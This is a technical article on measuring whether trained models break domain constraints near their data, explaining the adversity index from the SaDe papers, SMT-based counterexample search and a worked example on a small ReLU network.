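# Measuring a Trained Model's Robustness by Searching for Constraint Violations Near Its Data

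## Constraints, counterexamples and nearby inputs

Constraint checking in machine learning means determining whether a trained model obeys a stated rule. The rule may come from law, company policy or physics, and it normally covers every input the model could receive, most of which nobody has collected. It is easy to test the model on the collected inputs but difficult to check the rest. Inputs that differ only slightly from the collected ones deserve particular attention because new cases tend to resemble old ones.

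Here, a trained model is a function. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes a neural network as a graph of simple operations that together turn one list of numbers into another. One of the book's examples computes 2x + 1 and then applies a ReLU, which returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise, so the network is max(0, 2x + 1). Training adjusts the weights, in this case the 2 and the 1, until the outputs fit a set of examples. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the same input always gives the same output. A linear model is simpler. It multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results, plus a constant.

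Each input number is a feature, such as an applicant's income. Features come in different units, so practitioners often rescale each one to run from 0 to 1. If the incomes in a dataset run from 0 to 20,000 dollars, an income of 5,000 becomes 0.25. For a yes-or-no decision, the model outputs a score that is positive for approval and negative for refusal.

### Rules that cover every input

A domain constraint is a rule that a model's output must obey for every input in its domain. The term comes from *SaDe* (Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel, 2021), which presents a method for training models under such rules. The two examples here are also from that paper. A model that decides on loans must refuse any applicant who has no credit history and whose income is below 5,000 dollars. A model that predicts five kinds of household expense must not predict a total above the household's income.

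Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel (2023), in *DeepSaDe*, which extends the method to neural networks, write such rules in a common form:

for every x, if P(x) then C(f(x)).

Here x is an input, f(x) is the model's output, P is a condition on the input and C is a requirement on the output. In the loan rule, P(x) is "credit history is absent and income is below 5,000" and C(f(x)) is "the score is negative". An applicant with an income of 30,000 does not meet P, so the rule allows either decision. The expense rule has no condition, so it applies to every household. Its requirement also compares the output with income, which is part of the input, so the permitted total rises with income.

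A constraint that must hold "for every x" needs limits on x, because a rule about people need not hold for an impossible age such as 10,000. Goyal and colleagues therefore confine each feature to a range, by default from the smallest to the largest value in the training data. If even one feature can take any value in its range, there are still infinitely many inputs, so testing them one at a time cannot cover them all.

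### Why training does not secure the rule

Ordinary training lowers the model's average error on the examples. That objective does not include the rule, so the model learns the rule only to the extent that the data follow it. In the datasets that Goyal and colleagues used for *SaDe*, 614 loan records contain 30 violations of the loan rule, and 1,000 household records contain 862 violations of the expense rules, one of which caps going-out expenses at 5% of income. A model that fitted those records perfectly would reproduce every violation.

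The usual remedy is a penalty. For the expense rule, the training program minimises

prediction error + λ × average of max(0, predicted total − income),

where the average runs over the training households and λ sets how heavily violations count. A household with an income of 40,000 dollars and a predicted total of 43,000 adds 3,000 to the sum behind that average; with a predicted total of 39,000 it adds nothing. If λ is small, the best compromise may tolerate some violations for the sake of a closer fit. Raising λ can remove them from the training households, sometimes at a cost in accuracy. But a penalty of zero means zero on those households, and no term in the formula refers to any other.

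Applying the penalty at many more points may not fully fix this. Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026), in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, tried it on a function of a single input, about the easiest setting there is. They trained small networks on 100 noisy observations, required the learned curve never to fall, applied the penalty on a grid of 200 points and then tested the curve at 10,000. Only 2 of 100 training runs ended without a violation. The violations were slight. On average, the curve fell at 0.6% of the tested points, against 24% without any penalty, and it fell very gently. Wiedemann and colleagues attribute the failure to the penalty having no effect wherever the curve already satisfies the constraint, so later training steps that improve the fit can make the curve violate it again. In a run with a more flexible network, the penalty fell to zero on its grid while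 the curve still dipped between the grid points.

More inputs make this harder because a fixed number of points covers the space more thinly, and the household model has 13 inputs. In a companion test that required a bowl-shaped (convex) function, Wiedemann and colleagues drew 10,000 new points at every training step. The penalty method still failed in every run with two inputs, and its worst violation was about ten times larger with three inputs than with two.

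How much a slight violation matters depends on the rule. A small dip in a curve may do no harm in a rough forecast, but in a loan decision only the sign of the score matters, so even a tiny margin is enough for approval.

Some methods correct the model's output instead of using a penalty. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) notes that penalties generally cannot guarantee that a model will follow a rule once it is in use, particularly on inputs unlike the training data. Its method moves the network's output in repeated small steps towards the set of permitted outputs and, under certain mathematical conditions, gets as close as the user likes. A model without such a correction still needs to be checked for violations.

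### Counterexamples, and how near they lie

A counterexample is an input on which the model's output breaks the constraint. It need not appear in any dataset, and one is enough to show that the constraint does not hold for every x.

The most direct measurement is constraint accuracy, the share of data points on which the model's own prediction obeys the constraint. Goyal and colleagues report it for their models in *DeepSaDe* but object that it covers only a finite sample. They are right, but a sample can still indicate how common violations are. If 1,000 inputs drawn at random show no violation, the violation rate among further inputs from the same source is probably below 0.3%. This estimate no longer applies if the source changes, and it doesn't show where the violations are. Constraint accuracy can also mislead when a rule has a condition, because every point that fails the condition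 counts as a success. If a rule covers only applicants without a credit history, a loan model could score 99% because 99% of applicants have one, however it treats the others.

A small invented example shows what the figure can miss. Take applicants with no credit history, and a linear model with two further features, income and the amount requested. Incomes run from 0 to 20,000 dollars and amounts from 0 to 100,000, both rescaled to between 0 and 1. The score is

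2 × income − amount + 0.1.

An applicant in the data earns 4,000 dollars (0.20) and asks for 60,000 (0.60). The score is −0.10, so the model refuses, and the record counts as a success in constraint accuracy. Another applicant might earn 4,800 dollars (0.24) and ask for 50,000 (0.50). The score is then +0.08 and the model approves, although the income is still below 5,000 and there is still no credit history. This second applicant is a plausible counterexample.

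To say how near it lies takes a distance. In the ℓ∞ norm (read "L-infinity"), the distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any single feature. The two applicants differ by 0.04 in income and 0.10 in amount, so they are 0.10 apart. The data point around which one searches is the anchor point, and all inputs within distance δ of it form the norm ball of radius δ. With δ = 0.1, the ball around the first applicant holds every income from 0.10 to 0.30 together with every amount from 0.50 to 0.70. Drawn on paper, that is a square:

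| Feature | Anchor point | Range in the ball, δ = 0.1 | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 2,000 to 6,000 |
| Amount requested | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 50,000 to 70,000 |

The "ball" is therefore a box, which *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) calls an "ε-cube", with ε in place of δ. Straight-line distance would give a circle instead. The second applicant is about 0.108 from the first in a straight line, which is outside a circle of radius 0.1 but on the edge of the box. The box allows every feature to change by the full δ at once. Its size in real terms also depends on the scaling. Here 0.1 means 2,000 dollars of income and 10,000 dollars of loan. Whether both count as small changes depends on what they mean in lending, which the rescaled numbers don't show.

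The search stays near the data because searching the whole domain can return inputs that resemble nothing anyone has seen. Goyal and colleagues wanted counterexamples similar to a real record, and they counted an input as similar if it fell inside a small box around that record.

The best-known nearby counterexamples are adversarial examples. The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes them as modified inputs that remain similar to the original, for instance by some measure of distance, but change the model's prediction to one the attacker chose. Researchers found them in image classifiers more than a decade ago. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026), a standard network correctly labels 94.78% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy drops to 0% if each colour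 value may change by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255 (an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.03), because an attack finds a misclassified image near every image the network had labelled correctly. Models specially trained to resist such attacks do better, with accuracies of 27% to 64% under attack at the same radius and 82% to 94% on unaltered images (*VanillaBench*, 2026).

Flinkow and colleagues treat this kind of robustness as one logical constraint among others, which requires the model to give the anchor point's correct label to every x in the ball. It is the most-studied property of neural networks because, as Albarghouthi points out, it is generic. Someone who knows nothing about cats can still require that the label "cat" stay the same when a few pixels change. The loan rule, by contrast, applies to every applicant, whether or not there is a data point nearby, and it allows the decision to change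 within the box. A model that refuses at 4,900 dollars and approves at 5,100 therefore satisfies the rule, even though its decision changes over a tiny distance.

### Satisfiability

A box contains too many inputs to try one by one, but a computer can reason about all of them together if someone writes the search as a logical formula. A formula is satisfiable if some values of its variables make it true. For example, "a and not b" is satisfiable because it is true when a is true and b is false, while "a and not a" is unsatisfiable because it is false whatever a is. The satisfiability problem (SAT) is to decide whether a formula is satisfiable when its variables can only be true or false.

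Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) adds arithmetic to SAT. A SAT solver treats "x < y" and "y < x" as unrelated statements that could both be true. An SMT solver has the meaning of "<" built in, so it reports that the pair is unsatisfiable. Given "a + b > 3 and b < 1", it might return a = 3 and b = 0.5. These values are a witness, which anyone can check by substitution. An "unsatisfiable" result is stronger because it proves that no witness exists among infinitely many candidates.

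To check a constraint, one writes a formula that describes a counterexample: x lies in the ball, P(x) holds and C(f(x)) fails. For the first loan applicant, with credit history held at "none", the formula is

0.10 ≤ income ≤ 0.30, and 0.50 ≤ amount ≤ 0.70, and income < 0.25, and 2 × income − amount + 0.1 ≥ 0.

The formula is satisfiable because the second applicant satisfies it. With a smaller radius of 0.02, the highest score in the box is 2 × 0.22 − 0.58 + 0.1 = −0.04. The formula is then unsatisfiable, which proves that the model obeys the rule throughout the smaller box.

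"Satisfiable" is the undesirable result here, because it means that some input violates the constraint. The annual competition for neural-network verifiers, which are solvers specialised for such models, follows the same convention. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce an input that the organisers can run through the network, but they have no equally simple test for a claimed proof.

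Goyal and colleagues built the adversity index on this kind of search. It is the share of data points that have a counterexample within a fixed ℓ∞ distance.

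## The adversity index on three linear models

Goyal and colleagues introduced the adversity index in the first version of *SaDe*, posted on 1 December 2021. A revised version appeared in 2022 at ECML PKDD, a European machine-learning conference. Both versions are mainly about a training method whose models cannot break a given rule. This guarantee adds little if ordinary models obey the rule anyway, so the authors devised the index to check whether they do. The revised version defines the index in words. The first version also includes a formula, along with two companion measures that the authors later dropped.

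### The formula and a stricter companion

Write D for the set of data points and X for the bounded domain, meaning every combination of feature values within the permitted ranges. Goyal and colleagues define the index at radius δ as

The adversity index AdI(δ) is the fraction of points d in D for which some x in both X and the norm ball around d breaks the constraint.

A point counts once, however many counterexamples its box contains. In the published experiments, D is the training data. If 620 of 800 training households have a counterexample in their boxes, the index is 620/800 = 0.775.

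The companion measure, "K-satisfied", does not depend on the data. A model is K-satisfied if no input anywhere in X breaks a constraint in the set K. This restates the domain constraint as a yes-or-no property of the model.

A K-satisfied model always has an index of 0. The inputs that the formula covers around any data point all lie in X, and no input in X breaks the constraint. No data point therefore counts toward the numerator, so it is 0 whatever the radius.

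An index of 0 does not imply that a model is K-satisfied. The invented loan model from the previous section, with the score 2 × income − amount + 0.1, is an example if the data consist only of the applicant at income 0.20 and amount 0.60. At δ = 0.02 the box contains no counterexample, so the index is 0. But the model is not K-satisfied, because it approves the applicant at income 0.24 and amount 0.50, whom the rule excludes.

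A model can have an index of 0 even when most of the domain has not been searched. With 13 features, each ranging from 0 to 1, a box of radius 0.1 fills at most 0.2¹³ of the domain, less than one part in a billion, so a thousand such boxes cover less than a millionth of it.

Most of the remainder probably consists of inputs that will never occur. The ball is meant to exclude them, because a model doesn't need to be changed to handle customers who cannot exist. This is a good reason, but nearness to a record is only a rough proxy for feasibility. The formula gives each feature a continuous range, so a yes-or-no feature coded as 0 or 1 can take the value 0.05. The boxes also exclude possible customers who resemble nobody in the data. Later researchers have tried tighter limits on the search.

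### What the radius does

The index cannot fall as δ grows, because a larger ball around d contains the smaller one and any counterexamples in it. The index at δ is the share of data points whose distance to their nearest counterexample is at most δ.

At δ = 0, the ball contains only the data point itself, so the index is the fraction of points where the model's prediction breaks the constraint, or one minus constraint accuracy on the same points. At δ = 1, with every feature scaled to run from 0 to 1, each ball covers the whole domain, so the index is 0 for a K-satisfied model and 1 for any other. Because the radius changes what the index measures, a value reported without it means very little.

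The distance for a linear model can be calculated by hand. If every feature may change by up to δ, the score can rise by at most δ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. In the invented loan model the weights are 2 and −1, so the score can rise by at most 3δ. The applicant at 0.20 and 0.60 has a score of −0.10, which can reach zero when δ is 0.033, with an income still under the 5,000-dollar limit. The index for this one-person dataset therefore jumps from 0 to 1 at δ = 0.033.

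For the same reason, an ℓ∞ ball is a demanding test when there are many features. With 13 features of equal weight, the score can change 13 times as much as it could if only one feature moved.

### Training with a solver at every step

SaDe stands for "satisfiability descent". It is a variant of gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which repeatedly shifts the weights in the direction that lowers the error. An ordinary shift can land on weights that break the rule, so SaDe leaves the choice of each new set of weights to an SMT solver, Z3. In the published version, Goyal and colleagues run it as follows:

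1. The program takes a batch of five training records and turns them into soft requirements, such as "the score of this approved applicant is above 1" or "the prediction for this household is within 10% of the largest expense".
2. Z3 looks for weights that satisfy the domain constraint for every input in X and meet as many of the soft requirements as possible.
3. At those weights, the program computes which direction lowers the error on the whole training set. It confines the next weights to a box on that side of the current ones, so that each weight can move by at most a fixed amount.
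4. The program repeats this with the next five records. If Z3 finds no suitable weights in the box, or takes more than five seconds, the program turns back and continues from there.

At the end it returns the lowest-error weights it found. The batches are small because the solver became far too slow beyond a few dozen records.

The solver can often convert a requirement that must hold for every input in X into a condition on the weights alone, which it can check without testing any inputs. For example, a·x + b is positive for every positive x exactly when a and b are both nonnegative and not both zero.

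SaDe accepts only K-satisfied weights, so their adversity index must be 0 at every radius. The zeros reported for SaDe are therefore a check on the paper's code, and the paper's empirical findings concern the competing methods.

Two of the competing methods, semantic-based regularisation (SBR) and semantic loss (SL), add a penalty to the training error. The penalty grows as the predictions move away from satisfying a logical rule, and it is computed only on the training records. Its weight λ was chosen to give the fewest violations on a separate validation set, so these methods were not handicapped by a λ set too low. A third competitor, post-processing, trains a model without the rule, then replaces any prediction that breaks it. All the models are linear.

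### Three tasks with rule-breaking data

The loan and expense rules are the same as in the previous section. The third task is to assign each of 793 songs from the streaming company Tunify to one of five genres: rock, pop, classical, electronic or metal. The rule requires any song by the Beatles to be classified as rock or pop. A separate linear model scores each genre, and the song is assigned to the genre with the highest score.

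| Task | Constraint | Records that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Music genre | A Beatles song is rock or pop | 60 of 793 |
| Loans | No credit history and income below 5,000 dollars means refusal | 30 of 614 |
| Household expenses | Total at most the income, and going out at most 5% of income | 862 of 1,000 |

Some of these violations are deliberate. According to the first version, the authors changed some of the labels to break the rule. They did this because real data may contain a bias that the user does not want the model to learn, and a method that works only on clean data would be of limited use.

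The expense figure is high enough to need explanation. OpenML's *Filipino-Family-Income-and-Expenditure* (2022) describes the full survey of 41,544 households in the Philippines. Average spending on restaurants and hotels is 15,437 pesos and average income is 247,556, a ratio of about 6%. If that column is the "going out" expense, many households would exceed a 5% cap even if the experimenters didn't change the data.

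### What the search found

Goyal and colleagues trained each method ten times with five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data in turn serves as the test set. They then searched around every training record at two radii. The published averages are:

| Task | δ | SaDe | SBR | SL | Post-processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music genre | 0.01 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0 |
| Music genre | 0.1 | 0 | 0.089 | 0.024 | 0 |
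| Loans | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loans | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expenses | 0.01 | 0 | 0.056 | – | – |
| Expenses | 0.1 | 0 | 0.775 | – | – |

The dashes mark methods that the authors did not apply to the expenses task. For that task, "SBR" is the penalty from the previous section, applied to both expense rules.

On expenses, the penalty worked well on the households themselves. At most 5.6% of them have a prediction that breaks a rule, although 86% of the recorded expenses break one. The 5.6% is the index at δ = 0.01, which is an upper limit because the index cannot fall as δ grows. Constraint accuracy is therefore at least 94%, but that figure does not show how thin the safety margin is. On average, 72% of the households have their nearest counterexample at a distance between 0.01 and 0.1.

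The two penalties perform equally on music at the smaller radius, but at the larger one SBR has almost four times as many points with a counterexample as SL. This may be because SBR rewards the model only for a high probability of rock or pop, while SL also rewards it for low probabilities of the other three genres. Since the model predicts the genre with the highest score, lowering the other three should leave a wider margin. The paper reports no test of this explanation, and the SBR figure varies a good deal between runs (0.089 ± 0.031).

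The exact search for the music data, which Goyal and colleagues give in the first version's appendix, departs from the definition. It sets the artist to "The Beatles" for every song, whoever recorded it, and requires only the other features to stay within δ. If the published table rests on the same search, 0.089 is the share of songs that could receive a forbidden genre once their artist is changed to the Beatles and their other features are changed slightly. Classical recordings would be anchor points too, so the search would consider classical recordings by the Beatles, which are the kind of unrealistic input the ball was supposed to exclude.

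Taken literally, the definition would make the test very weak. If a yes-or-no feature marks the Beatles, every song by another artist is at distance 1 from any Beatles song. Such a song could never count at δ = 0.1, so the index would be low simply because most songs are by someone else. Replacing the artist avoids this problem, but the value at δ = 0 then no longer equals one minus constraint accuracy, because the search still changes the artist of most songs.

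For loans, the first version omits the index, saying that the domain contains no counterexample. That is a stronger result than the zeros in the published table. The published version concludes from those zeros that penalty methods can produce models that satisfy all constraints, but this follows only from the search of the whole domain, since the zeros were measured at a radius of 0.1.

According to the paper, nobody knows under which conditions a penalty leads to such a model. A linear model can easily obey the loan rule. If credit history is 1 for applicants who have one and 0 for the rest, training can lower the constant in the score and raise the weight on credit history by the same amount. This lowers the scores of applicants without a credit history and leaves the other scores unchanged. If the shift is large enough, the model refuses all applicants without a credit history, whatever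 their income, and so obeys the rule everywhere. The same method doesn't work for the expense rules, because they apply to every household and the limit moves with income. This can be only part of the explanation, since a feature that marks the Beatles would allow the same shift for music, where the penalties still left some counterexamples.

### Whether the radii are small

Goyal and colleagues justify the two radii by comparing them with the average ℓ∞ distance between two training records, which is 0.89 for music and 0.77 for expenses. They make the same argument for loans in their later study of neural networks, where they put the average at 0.97. A radius of 0.1 seems small next to these distances.

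The comparison is weaker than it looks because the distance counts only the largest difference in any feature. Two loan applicants who differ in a single yes-or-no answer, such as whether they are married, are already at distance 1, the maximum. The loan data have six categorical features, so we would expect an average close to 1 even if all the applicants had nearly the same income. The average therefore doesn't show whether 0.1 is a small change in income.

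Incomes in the loan data run from 150 to 81,000 dollars, with a median of about 3,800, according to *Exploratory Data Analysis on Loan Training Dataset*. A few very high earners stretch this range, so δ = 0.01 is about 800 dollars and δ = 0.1 is about 8,100, more than twice the median. A box of that size around a typical applicant includes everyone from the poorest person in the data to someone earning nearly 12,000 dollars, and it is hard to call all of these people similar.

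The household survey is even more skewed. Its incomes run from 11,285 to 11,815,988 pesos, so δ = 0.1 on the full survey's scale is about 1.18 million pesos, almost five times the average income. The 1,000 households used for SaDe probably don't include the very richest, which would narrow the range. But even if their top income were 3 million pesos, δ = 0.1 would be about 300,000 pesos, still above the survey's average.

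This is a reason to trust the 0.775 less. When the box is wider than a typical income, the search can start from an average household, lower its income to the minimum in the data and leave it with the spending habits of a much richer family. A linear model that predicts too much for very poor households would then have a counterexample near most of the dataset, and the index would count the same weakness hundreds of times. The value at δ = 0.01 is more trustworthy. With a top income of 3 million pesos, that radius is about 30,000 pesos, or 12% of the average income, which is a change a household might recognise. The penalty-trained model still fails near 5.6% of households at that radius, so the paper's main conclusion still holds that a penalty does not guarantee the rule, even close to the records it was computed on.

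### Accuracy and training time

The guarantee did not cost much accuracy on these tasks.

| Task | SaDe | SBR | SL | Post-processing | SaDe's training time relative to SBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music genre (accuracy) | 80.8% | 82.9% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 6 times |
| Loans (accuracy) | 78.0% | 78.4% | 78.3% | 78.5% | 1.6 times |
| Expenses (mean squared error, lower is better) | 192 | 243 | – | – | 27 times |

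Goyal and colleagues found no significant differences in accuracy. For loans, a useful baseline is a model that approves every application. Lenders approved 422 of the 614 applications in the original data, according to OpenML's *Loan-Predication* (2022), so that model would be right 69% of the time. All four methods are more accurate than this baseline by nine or ten percentage points.

The expense errors deserve less confidence. They cover only test records that obey the constraints, because a model that obeys the rule should disagree with a label that breaks it, and the correct label is unknown. This restriction is reasonable, but only 138 of the 1,000 households obey both expense rules, so each fold of 200 test households contributes about 28 to the comparison. The spread is therefore wide (192 ± 103 for SaDe against 243 ± 108 for the penalty), and SaDe's apparent advantage could easily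 be chance.

Training took longer because the solver has to verify at every step that the rule holds throughout the domain. The authors think that users of safety-critical systems would accept the delay. They also note that they kept training well after the error had levelled off, so some of the extra time was avoidable.

### A corrected model with a perfect score

Post-processing has an index of 0 on both music and loans, and its accuracy is as good as any other method's. The index treats the model and the correction as one function. The correction replaces every forbidden prediction with the highest-scoring permitted one, so the search cannot find an input that violates the constraints. Goyal and colleagues concede in the published version that SaDe has no advantage over post-processing on these two tasks.

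In the first version, Goyal and colleagues had tried to show that it does have one. Their third measure, the robustness index, is the share of loan records near which one can construct two almost identical applicants who receive opposite decisions. Neither applicant has a credit history. One earns just under 5,000 dollars and the other just over, and their incomes differ by less than ε = 0.001 on the rescaled range, or about 80 dollars on the full range of incomes. Their other features are identical and within δ of the record's. Goyal and colleagues report values of 0.67 and 0.69 for post-processing and 0 for SaDe.

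For example, suppose the uncorrected model gives an applicant with no credit history and an income of 5,020 dollars a score of +0.30. Because the model is linear, an otherwise identical applicant with an income of 4,990 dollars gets almost the same score, and the uncorrected model would approve both. The correction rejects the applicant with 4,990 dollars, as the rule requires, but leaves the other approval unchanged, so a 30-dollar difference in income changes the decision.

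The robustness index also shows how much the model depends on the correction to obey the rule. Wherever the index finds such a pair, the uncorrected model would have approved, or come very close to approving, an applicant whom the rule excludes. For about two thirds of the records, the uncorrected model conflicts with the rule somewhere nearby, and the adversity index is 0 only because the correction catches the error. Removing the correction, or reusing the model in a system without it, would bring the violations back.

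SaDe's value of 0 is due partly to the model being linear, and not only to how it was trained. A linear score has no sudden jumps, so if it is below zero for every applicant without a credit history who earns less than 5,000 dollars, it can be at most very slightly above zero for someone who earns 80 dollars more. Almost any linear model that obeys the loan rule everywhere, including one trained with a penalty, would therefore do well on the robustness index.

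It is also debatable whether a high value is a fault. The loan rule has a sharp limit at 5,000 dollars, so any model that satisfies it and approves some applicants just above the limit must treat nearly identical people differently. SaDe's model avoids this by also rejecting applicants just above the limit, although the rule allows the lender to approve them. A lender legally bound to the exact figure might prefer the corrected model, which rejects only applicants excluded by the law or by the model itself. If the figure merely stands for "low income", SaDe's model seems better, since nothing important changes at 5,000 dollars. The better choice depends on the purpose of the rule, which the robustness index does not measure.

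Goyal and colleagues' other objection to post-processing is that it needs a known way to repair a prediction. The repair is obvious for a forbidden genre or a forbidden approval, but not for expenses. If a household has an income of 40,000 and the model predicts 20,000 for food, 3,000 for going out and 20,000 for everything else, the total is 3,000 too high, and the rule does not determine which expense to cut. Cutting all of them in proportion brings the total to 40,000 but leaves 2,791 for going out, which is still above the 5% limit of 2,000.

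In this case a second step solves the problem. After the proportional cut, one can lower the prediction for going out to 2,000, which cannot break the first rule again because both rules only set upper limits. The prediction for food is then about 18,600. Applying the 5% limit first and the proportional cut second also satisfies both rules, but the prediction for food is then about 19,000. Neither answer is more correct, so the objection is strongest as a complaint about arbitrariness. Repairs may undo each other when some rules also set lower limits, such as a minimum for food.

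Output-correction methods such as *HardNet++* now make the choice automatically, so the objection is somewhat weaker than it was in 2021. Goyal and colleagues left post-processing out of the comparison in their neural-network study because it works only for simple constraints.

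## How a solver searches the ball, worked on a four-point example

For a linear model, one can calculate by hand the distance from a data point to its nearest counterexample, but a neural network needs a search. Each of its ReLUs is either on, passing its input through, or off, returning 0, and the network follows a different linear formula for each combination of on and off ReLUs. Even a small ball can contain points with several different combinations, and the counterexamples may all share one of them.

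### The query for one anchor point

As with the loan model, the query for an anchor point asks for an input inside the ball that satisfies the condition P and makes the output break the requirement C. The loan model's score was a single linear expression, but a ReLU is not linear. Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin, in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks* (2024), give each ReLU two variables, b for its input and a for its output, and replace a = max(0, b) with

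a ≥ 0, and a ≥ b, and (a = 0 or a = b).

If a = 0, then b cannot be positive and the ReLU is off. If a = b, then b cannot be negative and the ReLU is on. Everything except the "or" is linear arithmetic, so a network with n ReLUs adds n two-way choices to the formula. In their own small example, a network with one input and two ReLUs must not give a positive output for any input of 0 or less. The input −3 gives an output of 10, which violates this requirement, so the formula is satisfiable.

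All the weights in this query are known numbers. During training under a constraint, as in SaDe, they are unknowns, so "weight × income" is a product of two unknowns. Training is also logically harder because the solver must find weights for which every x obeys the rule, whereas a check only has to determine whether some x breaks it. Goyal and colleagues note that current SMT solvers cannot train a whole neural network this way because the formulas become highly non-linear.

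Zavatteri and colleagues avoid the harder problem by alternating between training and checking. They train a network normally, then use a solver to search the whole domain for inputs that break the rule. If the solver finds one, they pair it with the nearest output that obeys the rule, add this pair and some similar ones to the training data, and train again. They stop when the solver proves that there are none. They concede that the loop could run for a very long time or even forever, but argue that it very probably ends.

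When C has several parts, its negation splits into separate queries. The expense rule sets two limits, so one query looks for a household whose predicted total is too high, and the other looks for one whose predicted spending on going out is too high. One satisfiable query is enough to count the anchor point as having a violation nearby, and the point passes only if both are unsatisfiable. The music rule, which requires a Beatles song to be rock or pop, needs three queries. Each checks whether one of the other genres (classical, electronic or metal) can outscore both rock and pop. An "or" in the condition P also splits into separate queries.

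The standard format for neural-network verifiers uses such alternatives. Each specification lists alternative sets of inequalities, and a counterexample must satisfy every inequality in at least one set (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). For an image classifier with 100 classes, robustness gives 99 alternatives, one for each wrong class.

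### Four anchor points

Consider an invented network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

f = 2h₁ + h₂ − 0.3

The rule requires f ≤ 0 whenever x₁ ≤ 0.5, so a counterexample is an input with x₁ ≤ 0.5 and f > 0. The dataset has four points, and δ is 0.1.

| Point | x₁ | x₂ | f | Rule at the point itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.60 | −0.05 | obeyed |
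| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.30 | obeyed |
| C | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | does not apply |
| D | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.20 | broken |

Constraint accuracy is 75%, because only D breaks the rule.

**Point A.** The ball covers x₁ from 0.35 to 0.55 and x₂ from 0.50 to 0.70, and the condition limits x₁ to at most 0.50. In the remaining region, x₂ is never below x₁, so h₂ equals x₂ − x₁ throughout. The input to h₁ ranges from −0.15 to 0.20, so the solver has to consider two cases.

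With h₁ on, the output simplifies to

f = 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + (x₂ − x₁) − 0.3 = x₁ + 3x₂ − 2.3.

Maximizing a linear expression under linear limits is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The maximum here is 0.3, at (0.5, 0.7). That input meets the condition and breaks the rule, so the query is satisfiable and A counts towards the index.

With h₁ off, f is x₂ − x₁ − 0.3, and x₁ + x₂ can be at most 1. The maximum of f is exactly 0, at (0.35, 0.65), which the rule allows. A solver that began with this case would find no violation and would have to check the other case. It would also have to allow for rounding error, since double-precision arithmetic gives about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ at that input instead of 0.

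**Point B.** Both inputs run from 0.20 to 0.40. Their sum is at most 0.80, so the input of h₁ is at most −0.20 and h₁ is off everywhere in the ball. The input of h₂ runs from −0.20 to 0.20, so h₂ can be off or on. If it is off, f is −0.3. If it is on, f is x₂ − x₁ − 0.3, which is at most −0.1. In both cases f stays below 0, so the query is unsatisfiable. This proves that every input in the ball obeys the rule.

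In the ball around **point C**, x₁ runs from 0.70 to 0.90, but a counterexample needs x₁ ≤ 0.5, so the solver can determine that the query is unsatisfiable without analyzing the network. The output is positive throughout the ball, but the rule does not restrict it there.

**Point D.** This point is its own counterexample, so no search is necessary.

Two of the four points have a counterexample in their ball, so the adversity index is 0.5.

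### Points that the condition never reaches

B and C both pass. For B, the solver proves that the network satisfies the constraint wherever the condition holds in the ball. C passes only because the condition holds nowhere in its ball, so it would pass with any network. Without points like C, the index is 2/3.

The same thing can happen on a much larger scale in real data, as it did with songs by artists other than the Beatles. Loan applicants with a credit history are another case. If credit history is coded as 0 or 1, every applicant who has one passes at any radius below 1, so the index at those radii cannot exceed the share of applicants without one.

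We can easily find the affected points by dropping the network and the negated requirement from the query and checking only whether some input in the ball satisfies P. If P is a limit on a single feature, this takes one comparison.

Leaving these points out can make the index fall as the radius grows. Suppose the example had a fifth point at (0.55, 0.30). Its ball first meets the condition at δ = 0.05, where f is still −0.3. The point would then add one to the denominator but no counterexample, so the index would fall from 2/3 to 2/4 even though no point had become safer. Using only the anchor points that satisfy P themselves keeps the denominator fixed, but it ignores points just outside the condition. It seems best to keep the original index and also report how many balls never meet the condition.

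### The index as a function of the radius

A single radius hides how close each point is to counting. In this example, one can work out the exact distances.

- D counts from δ = 0.
- Around A both ReLUs are on, so f is x₁ + 3x₂ − 2.3. Raising both inputs by δ gives −0.05 + 4δ, which is positive once δ exceeds 0.0125.
- For B, the best move is to lower x₁ and raise x₂, which gives f = 2δ − 0.3. This is positive once δ exceeds 0.15. Raising both inputs instead would not turn h₁ on until δ exceeded 0.2.
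- C has to reach x₁ = 0.5, which takes δ = 0.3. The ball then includes (0.5, 0.9), where f is 0.9.

The index is therefore a step function:

| Radius | Points that count | Adversity index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.0125 | D | 0.25 |
| above 0.0125, up to 0.15 | D, A | 0.50 |
| above 0.15, below 0.3 | D, A, B | 0.75 |
| 0.3 and above | all | 1 |

The value of 0.5 at δ = 0.1 does not show that A fails at an eighth of that radius, or that B would fail at just over 1.5 times that radius.

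A solver can also compute these distances for larger networks. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, do this for classifiers with a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each wrong class, the program finds the smallest ℓ∞ change that brings the score of that class level with the correct one, and the smallest of these changes is the distance. In the usual encoding, a ReLU with input z between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive, has an extra variable s that must be 0 or 1:

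a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·s, a ≤ z − l·(1 − s).

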